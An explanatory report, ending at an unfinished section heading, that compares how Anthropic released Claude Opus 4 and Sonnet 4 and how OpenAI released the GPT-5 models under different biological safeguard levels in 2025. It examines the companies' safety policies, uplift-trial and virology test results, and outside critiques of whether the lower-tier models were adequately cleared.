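# Sibling AI models released under different biological safeguard levels: Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025

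## What was released, and what did the two safeguard levels mean?

In 2025 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a family of large language models with stronger protections against biological misuse on some models than on others. On 22 May Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first model it released under a new, stricter set of safeguards, while Sonnet 4 had the same set as all earlier Anthropic models. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5, a name that covers six models. OpenAI put the "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, in its High category for biological and chemical capability. It did not announce that classification for the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT.

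Both decisions were driven by the worry that a model that can help a student fix a failed virology experiment might also help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call this help uplift, and measure it as the ratio or difference between people's scores on a task with and without the model. Each company had voluntarily adopted a written policy that set a risk threshold and promised stronger protections for any model that reached it.

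Sibling models are models of the same generation that a developer releases together under one family name. They differ in size, speed or reasoning. A safeguard level is the set of protections against misuse and theft that a developer's policy assigns to a model. In both the Claude 4 and GPT-5 families, some siblings had the heavier biological safeguards (the upper tier) and the others were released without them (the lower tier).

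A model assigned a heavier safeguard level cannot be released until the required protections are ready. A developer that assigns levels model by model can launch lower-tier sibling models before the heavier safeguards are ready, and can keep selling them without the added cost. Whether this let Anthropic and OpenAI keep their launch dates and product ranges depends first on how much freedom their own rules gave them.

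### Anthropic's policy in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The first version dates from September 2023. Version 2.2 governed the Claude 4 launch and took effect eight days before it, on 14 May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 that July.

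The 2025 policy pairs Capability Thresholds, levels of ability that Anthropic sets in advance, with the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The threshold at issue for Claude 4 was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix sets out a comparison between what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding, up to a year of time and no specialist expertise at the start.

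Anthropic acknowledged in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It also kept a list of particular capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, which it considered too sensitive to publish. The public wording differs slightly between the main table ("create/obtain and deploy") and the appendix ("obtaining, producing, or deploying"), and the appendix version is easier to satisfy.

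The safeguards are grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who had them could run it without protections. ASL-2 is the baseline. Its deployment standard includes a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated misuse detection and a bounty for people who report ways around the refusals. Its security standard calls for defences that can stop most opportunistic attackers.

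ASL-3 requires Anthropic to show, by having people attack the system, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic must also show that it can find and close breaches quickly. For Opus 4, the new protections included real-time classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs as they appear and can block them. The security standard requires protection against criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic.

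The amendment of 14 May narrowed that security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders acting for a state; version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's protections, is more likely than theft to give them that access. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the company still relaxed one of the conditions for ASL-3 about a week before it first released a model under it, which is relevant to how it kept its release date.

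An earlier revision, in October 2024, made it easier to give sibling models different levels. Anthropic had used "ASL" for both classes of model and sets of safeguards, but it then kept the term for safeguards alone so that it could apply them according to specific capabilities. Its general reasoning in the 2025 text is that the strictest safeguards should go on the models that pose the greater risk, leaving more flexibility for the rest. Under these rules, Anthropic assigns a level to each model rather than to a whole family.

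### Which Claude models needed testing, and who decided

Anthropic did not have to test every model in full. The process begins with a preliminary assessment, whose purpose is to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The model shows a gain of at least four times in Effective Compute on automated tests in the risky domains. Effective Compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it.
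- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing capability out of a model have accumulated, counted in calendar time because Anthropic had no better measure.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, may also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing.

This rule suits successive models, each compared with the one before, better than siblings, because a smaller sibling will rarely be notably more capable than a larger one that Anthropic has just assessed. Read literally, the policy might have let Anthropic assess Opus 4, find Sonnet 4 weaker and stop there, although being weaker than a model that needs ASL-3 is no evidence that ASL-2 is enough. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the two models, reports that staff evaluated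 several snapshots of both, taken at different points in training. Some were helpful-only models, test versions without refusals, which show capabilities that refusals could otherwise hide.

Anthropic's policy requires a comprehensive assessment to show that a model is below the danger threshold. Evaluators call tests meant to show this rule-out evaluations, as opposed to rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must map the likely threats and produce strong evidence that the model lacks the skills needed to carry them out. It must also try to elicit the model's best performance with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast informally how far scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it. It then applies ASL-3 and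 runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, the level Anthropic expected to require for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, which a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the determination. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy requires Anthropic to notify both bodies of a deployment decision, but not to obtain their consent.

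When it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic explained that its policy allows it to release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. It had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3, and it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic can always protect a model more than the policy requires, but the policy makes the higher standard compulsory when Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, so the upgrade was compulsory. It did determine that Sonnet 4's relevant capabilities had not improved enough to require ASL-3.

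The policy also covers a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions in one domain to a weaker model. If no such measure is adequate, Anthropic has to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. A lower-tier sibling is therefore useful as a fallback as well as a product.

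### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) has a similar structure, and OpenAI acknowledged that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The concern in each is severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

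Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High biological and chemical capability if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before offering a High model to outsiders. A model would have Critical capability if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI committed to halt development of such a model until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

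OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold are similar but not identical. Both concern people with some technical background but no special expertise. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one. Other things being equal, OpenAI's baseline is slightly poorer, which makes its threshold slightly easier to cross. Anthropic's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had moved to a list of subjects for further research. Neither company specifies how large the effect must be. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's term "significantly". Deciding whether a model near either threshold has crossed it is therefore a matter of judgement.

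At OpenAI that judgement begins with the Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company. It reviews a report on the model's capabilities, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI states that its leaders appoint the group's members and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions. At both companies, the people who decide a model's level also run the business that sells it, although OpenAI explicitly gives its board the power to reverse their decisions.

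The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release (such as its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3), agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

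A footnote adds that a model distilled from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. No similar footnote covers small models derived from a parent above the threshold, which is the harder case in a model family that includes a High model.

OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently. Every covered model goes through automated tests with indicative scores set in advance. If the model stays below those scores, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. The group may also ask for deeper study, and the final judgement rests on all the evidence. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that a model that has not been cleared is treated as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5's thinking model as High without definitive evidence, which its framework allowed but did not require.

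### The six GPT-5 models and the router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses six model names that ordinary users never saw. Two refer to fast models, gpt-5-main and the smaller gpt-5-main-mini. Three refer to reasoning models, from largest to smallest: gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. The sixth, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses more computation for each answer by working in parallel.

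OpenAI presented GPT-5's main model as the successor to GPT-4o, its previous chat model, and the thinking model as the successor to o3. OpenAI had therefore already separated fast models from thinking models before it brought both lines under one name, treated one of them as High and gave it heavier safeguards.

In ChatGPT, a router sends each question to either the fast model or the thinking model. It decides in real time, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI's published description does not list biological risk among these criteria. OpenAI keeps training the router on usage signals, including how often people switch models by hand and how often answers prove correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over.

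This arrangement makes the phrase "default GPT-5" ambiguous. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), called GPT-5 the new default in ChatGPT, where it replaced GPT-4o, o3 and three other models for signed-in users. That default was the routed system, in which the fast model answered most questions. Paying users could also pick the thinking model themselves.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that "gpt-5" in the application programming interface (API), which software developers use to reach the models, is the reasoning model itself, with no router in front of it. The API also offered ChatGPT's non-reasoning model, as "gpt-5-chat-latest", at the same price. Developers could turn gpt-5's reasoning down to a minimum, but OpenAI warned that this did not turn it into ChatGPT's non-reasoning model. The statement that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High is thus correct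 for developers who called "gpt-5", but for ChatGPT users it was correct only for answers from the thinking model.

The table lists all eight sibling models and the safeguard levels given in their developers' launch documents. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card does not list launch channels.

| Model | Launch channel | Stated biological safeguard level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | ASL-3, as a precaution |
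| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | ASL-2 |
| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT, through the router or by choice for paying users; API, as gpt-5 | High, as a precaution |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | ChatGPT, for Pro subscribers | High, as a setting of gpt-5-thinking |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | ChatGPT, after usage limits; API, as gpt-5-mini | Category not stated; same system-level safeguards as gpt-5-thinking |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | API, as gpt-5-nano | Not stated |
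| gpt-5-main | ChatGPT, through the router; API, as gpt-5-chat-latest | Not stated |
| gpt-5-main-mini | ChatGPT, after usage limits | Not stated |

Anthropic assigned Sonnet 4 to ASL-2 and gave a reason. OpenAI assigned no level to three of its six models, so their place in the lower tier is inferred from what it left out. OpenAI's High designation almost certainly excludes those three, although it wrote in the system card that it had decided to treat "this launch" as High, which could mean the whole family. The same passage goes on to discuss only gpt-5-thinking, and the launch post names only the thinking model. OpenAI also described its system-level biological protections as covering all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, its pro setting and gpt-5-thinking-mini, without mentioning the other three.

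Under the framework, gpt-5-main could have ended up without a designation either because the Safety Advisory Group examined it and found it below the High threshold, or because OpenAI judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching that threshold. In the second case, the framework would not have applied to it. It is unclear from OpenAI's launch documents which of these happened.

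## Why was Opus 4 placed under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 not?

Anthropic decided to give its "next, most advanced model" ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model would need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report accompanying the Claude 4 launch, explains that the company made this decision after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. The company wanted the protections working before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

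Because Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4, it focused its testing on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. An unclear result for Opus 4 would only confirm the chosen level. This helped because determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Anthropic could release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 only after finding that it was safe at that level.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that such a finding requires the model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so falling just short is not enough. Anthropic did not give a number for the margin, which is much of the reason the split is hard to judge.

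The public evidence covers only biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic does not publish those results.

For the biological tests, Anthropic used helpful-only models where it had them, let the models reason at length in most tests, and gave them search or specialist software where the task called for it. It gave the decision-makers a report with all the scores from every snapshot tested. The published scores come from the released models unless Anthropic notes otherwise. The table lists the tests relevant to ASL-3.

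| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times (earlier snapshot) |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed; the experts' judgement | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
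| Long-form virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Virology troubleshooting test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three of four |
| DNA screening test | One complete design that passes several screens | Not reached | Not reached |

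### The acquisition uplift trial

Of these tests, the uplift trial comes closest to the wording of the CBRN-3 threshold, because it measures what people can do with a model. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with access to extended thinking and a research tool. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and gave them no hints about how to use the tools. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps. The participants did no laboratory work.

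The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Relative to the control group, the uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 (Anthropic evidently calculated these from unrounded averages). Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2, had an uplift of 1.53 times under the same rubric.

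Every participant made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) adds that the groups with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

Opus 4's uplift was therefore within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 times would have required an average of 70%, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%. Anthropic judged this close enough to the 2.8 threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3.

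This was a reasonable reading of a small trial. The uplift ratio depends heavily on the control score. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of 2.8. An error of 2.5 points could easily occur in a group of 8 to 10 people whose average has a margin of error of 13 points. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the controls would have had to average 15%, a much larger error but still within the margin.

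On the other hand, the band was already somewhat cautious. Anthropic derived its limits from an analysis of the threat, then applied similar limits to a written exercise that it considered a substantially weaker proxy for the real world. An uplift of 2.8 times in the exercise probably corresponds to less in practice. Anthropic was cautious again in treating a result near the top of the band as unresolved. It did not publish a cutoff for how near a result had to be, so we can tell only from its decisions that it considered 2.53 too close and 1.70 far enough away.

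Another problem with the Sonnet 4 figure is that participants used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect the outcome to change its determination.

That expectation is plausible if it means only that the released Sonnet 4 would not have crossed 2.8. Its users would have needed to score 70%, 28 points more than they did and more than the Opus 4 group scored. But the policy also requires a margin below the threshold. If users of the released version had scored 55%, the uplift would have been 2.2 times, closer to Opus 4's than to Sonnet 3.7's. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether 2.2 was far enough below the threshold, and the published trial can't show what it would have decided.

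### How solid is the 21-point gap?

The difference between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups is 21 percentage points. Whether chance could explain it depends on what the ± figures mean, and Anthropic does not define them in its account of the trial. For two independent groups the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so ±13 and ±11 give √(13² + 11²), or about 17. There are three common conventions:

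- **95% confidence intervals.** The gap is 21 ± 17 points, or somewhere from 4 to 38. The trial would then show a real difference, but only just.
- **Standard deviations**, which describe how far individual participants' scores spread around the average. The uncertainty in each average is then much smaller, because it shrinks with the square root of the group's size. The standard error of the gap is about 6.0 points with eight people in each group and 5.4 with ten. The gap is between 3.5 and 3.9 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference.
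- **Standard errors of each average.** The gap is then only 1.2 standard errors. If the two models were equally useful, chance would still produce a gap this large more than one time in five.

The last of these is the least likely. A standard error of 13 points in a group of 8 to 10 people implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of 37 to 41 points. Anthropic did not publish the scale, but if it ran from 0 to 100%, that is close to the largest spread possible with an average of 25%. Most of the control group would have had to score near zero and a few near full marks, which is hard to reconcile with everybody in the trial making critical failures.

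So the trial probably shows that the Opus 4 group did better, but it measures the size of the difference poorly. The ± figures also don't account for the weaker Sonnet 4 snapshot. If they are confidence intervals, and the released Sonnet 4 would have raised its group's average by just five points, the gap would shrink to 16 ± 17, and the trial would no longer show a clear difference between the two models.

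The comparison with the control group has the same weakness. Sonnet 4's users were 17 points ahead of people with only the internet. If the reported ranges are confidence intervals, the uncertainty is again about 17 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to 34 points. A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect, which limits how well it can rule one out.

### The long-form virology tasks

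Two tests in which no human took part pose the clearest difficulty for the Sonnet 4 decision. Anthropic built them with Deloitte, Signature Science and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In both, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, on the processes involved in obtaining a pathogen. Each task combines workflow design with laboratory protocols, and the model succeeds only if it gets every subtask right.

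Anthropic divided the scores into three zones. A score below 0.50 rules out concern at the ASL-3 level, a score above 0.80 rules it in, and a score in between requires more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, which is above the upper threshold, and 0.720 on the second, which is in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone.

Anthropic had set out to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The threshold for doing so was 0.50, and Sonnet 4 exceeded it by 0.05 on one task and 0.135 on the other. Anthropic said it believed Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but being below that threshold is not enough to rule out ASL-3.

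The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is 0.28 on the first task but only 0.085 on the second, where both models are in the same zone. The gains over Sonnet 3.7 came mainly from designing molecular sequences, and less from the laboratory protocols.

Anthropic scored both tasks cautiously, in ways that tend to raise the models' scores. On the first task it reported the best of five attempts. On the second it used "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. It also reported the second task's best score from any snapshot, and for part of that task it replaced Sonnet 4 with a helpful-only derivative because the main model refused. A user who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one gets less from five attempts than the score suggests, so a middling score is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Still, Anthropic set its zones for this test, and a score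 in the middle zone was supposed to prompt a further step.

Anthropic did not say which further evaluation determined Sonnet 4's safeguard level. The obvious candidates are the uplift trial and the red-teaming, since it performed well below Opus 4 in both. If Anthropic relied on these, part of the follow-up testing used a snapshot that was probably weaker than the released model.

Anthropic's descriptions of the result also differ in strength. In the system card, it wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. It repeated the passage almost word for word in a footnote to the activation report, but wrote there that the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds. "Remained below" fits the uplift trial and the rule-in line for the virology tasks, but "did not approach" is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 against a line of 0.80.

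Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review of catastrophic risks from all its models, later simplified the standard. It gives 0.80 as the ASL-3 threshold for the virology tasks and omits the 0.50 line. It also treats 2.8 times as the ASL-3 threshold in the uplift trial, whereas the 2025 text called 2.8 the top of the acceptable range and 5 the start of significant added risk. Under the simplified standard, which has no middle range, Sonnet 4 passes every numerical test and Opus 4 fails on one virology task.

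### Red-teaming and the tests of knowledge

Red-teaming here means that experts talk to a model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days doing this with helpful-only and ordinary versions of the models. Anthropic set no pass mark, but asked the experts whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

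The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm, and they placed it near Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 gave fuller and more accurate answers in some areas but still did badly in other important ones.

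Several outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from every model they had tested before. Anthropic featured this remark prominently in its reasoning but did not publish the testers' names or reports. However, a bioengineering and biosecurity expert who spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help specialists develop new biological threats, the concern at ASL-4, found it about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Sonnet 3.7. The two findings are compatible if Opus 4's advance was in guiding less skilled people, the group CBRN-3 is about.

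The question-and-answer tests separated the siblings much less. In one of them, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the model must select all the correct statements, and no incorrect ones, about practical laboratory problems, often with images. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic considered its threshold reached if a model matched them. All three recent Claude models did so comfortably. In the system card, Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 slightly lower. The later risk report gives Sonnet 3.7's score as 39.7% but contradicts the system card by ranking it above Opus 4.

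Taken literally, the result means Sonnet 4 failed this rule-out test, as its ASL-2 predecessor had. Anthropic set the result aside because it considered the test saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between models. A few months later, Anthropic used the same test to illustrate how quickly Claude had overtaken specialists, and pointed out that the virologists had been answering questions in their own fields. Anthropic should probably have given the result some weight when it cleared Sonnet 4, since it later relied on the same test to show why biological risk deserves attention.

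On 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17. The threshold was 27, and Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because human experts marked the answers. The test provides no evidence of a large gap between the two Claude 4 models, and only weak evidence against one.

LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, showed a modest gap between the two models. Anthropic used four parts of it: reading figures, understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human baseline on all but figures, where it was far below. Sonnet 4 was approaching the baseline on the same three parts. Neither model reached the threshold, which required human-level performance on all four. Anthropic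 ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user could have had.

Another SecureBio test measured whether a model could design orders that would get past DNA synthesis companies' checks and still work. Every model could meet one of these requirements, but none could meet both.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1, scores too close to separate the models. All three were clearly below the rule-out bar on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, some answers cleared the lower bar, partly because the models could find published results instead of working them out. Anthropic considered both Claude 4 models far from the ASL-4 threshold. Opus 4 improved on its predecessor in the ASL-3 tests of practical, multi-step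 help, but not in creative biology.

### Anthropic's case for the split

Anthropic based its decision on several results. Opus 4 outperformed Sonnet 4 in the uplift trial, the red-teaming, both virology tasks and LAB-Bench. Sonnet 4's results were usually closer to those of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged safe under ASL-2. Agreement between different kinds of test is better evidence than one noisy trial, and makes it very likely that Opus 4 was the more dangerous model.

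The agreement between the tests is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. Deloitte's staff graded the uplift trial, did the ASL-3 red-teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped build the virology tasks. If they overestimated the importance of some step in the process, the same error could appear in several results.

The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 has a further weakness. If Anthropic clears each model because it is only slightly more capable than one already cleared, a series of small improvements can cross the threshold without any single release causing alarm. Anthropic recognised this danger when discussing the creative biology test, where it refused to treat parity with the previous model as strong evidence. The same caution applies to Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7.

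The precautionary argument for Opus 4 is simpler. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published by TIME at the launch, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", without claiming to know that it was risky. He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" in such cases because one successful attacker could kill far more people with a pathogen than with other weapons. Wrongly moving Opus 4 up to ASL-3 would have wasted money and inconvenienced some users, whereas wrongly leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 would have put a dangerous model on sale with only baseline protections. The evidence for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 therefore had to be stronger than the evidence for moving Opus 4 up, but in the published results it is not obviously so.

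### What the tests measure, according to Epoch AI

The most detailed outside critique, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), came three weeks after the launch from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight developers and found Anthropic's the most thorough, with ten evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But they question what even the best of this testing can establish.

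Anthropic did not publish the uplift trial's rubric, explain where its limits of 2.8 and 5 times came from, or give the range of possible scores. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If the maximum score is 100%, uplift could not exceed four times, and no model could have reached the upper limit, however dangerous it was. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. Epoch AI guessed that it means the share of the assisted score above the control score. That definition fits the numbers, since a fivefold uplift gives (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8, but it would make the alternative limit equally unreachable.

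Anthropic withheld some details because a full rubric could help an attacker. Epoch AI accepted this but pointed out that disclosing a score's range reveals nothing sensitive. It also noted that a developer testing its own models has reason to test too lightly or report too little, since finding a danger makes a release more expensive. Because the developer runs the tests and withholds some of the details, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

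Among the public tests, Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than LAB-Bench because it focuses on practical know-how that experts rarely write down. LAB-Bench's protocol questions require a model to spot artificial errors in published protocols, but an attacker could read the correct version. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic was mistaken to call the virology test saturated. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The Claude models had reached Anthropic's threshold, which was set at the experts' average score.

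The larger objection is that the tests barely measure the practical obstacles to making a weapon. People who doubt that language models add much biological risk stress that manual laboratory skill takes practice and that the equipment is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Epoch AI thought these sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, and noted that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift measured in a test translates to the real world. Its only laboratory trial by then, a 2024 pilot with eight people, had found no uplift.

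Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4. The tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they made it plausible enough that Anthropic could not dismiss it, and that doubt was enough to justify activating ASL-3.

The same reasoning fits Sonnet 4 less well. Epoch AI argued that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but that a good result is ambiguous. Sonnet 4 beat the expert average in virology troubleshooting and landed in the middle zone on both long-form tasks, so the case for clearing it depends mainly on Deloitte's judgement and on a trial of an earlier snapshot. That case may well be correct, and the published evidence contains no sign that Sonnet 4 was dangerous. But the evidence supports ranking Opus 4 above Sonnet 4 much better than it supports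 placing a safety threshold between them.

### Did Anthropic ever settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3?

At launch, Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and left open the possibility of moving it to ASL-2. Nine months later, it had neither moved the model nor confirmed that it had crossed the threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its successors posed. Its reasons were that it knew too little about the skills of likely attackers, that experts disagreed about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and that its tests used safer substitutes for the real tasks. It concluded only that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold. Sonnet 4 remained at ASL-2 based on the same trial and red-teaming results.

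Anthropic revised its overall estimate that August, but for an unrelated reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low" after finding that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards.

Anthropic never showed that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but the company's provisional decision became the basis for a rule. Since the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities match or exceed Opus 4's, as measured by automated tests. It reserves the expensive uplift trial for weaker models, whose level is in doubt.

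## Why did OpenAI treat GPT-5's thinking model as High?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, applied its heavier safeguards to a model without having shown that they were needed. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it judged the model to be "on the cusp" of that ability. It applied the safeguards mainly for "organizational readiness", because later updates to gpt-5-thinking might be more capable and it wanted to be prepared for them.

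Anthropic had also chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 in advance, but its test results then made that level compulsory, and OpenAI reported no such result. The steps that OpenAI's framework lists for the Safety Advisory Group do not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High, although the list is not meant to be complete. OpenAI also committed in the framework to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination. The decision on gpt-5-thinking fits that passage best.

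The designation was therefore mostly a decision about preparation, and no test score determined which models it had to cover. This makes it harder to say why OpenAI applied it to one GPT-5 model and not to its siblings.

### OpenAI's own tests

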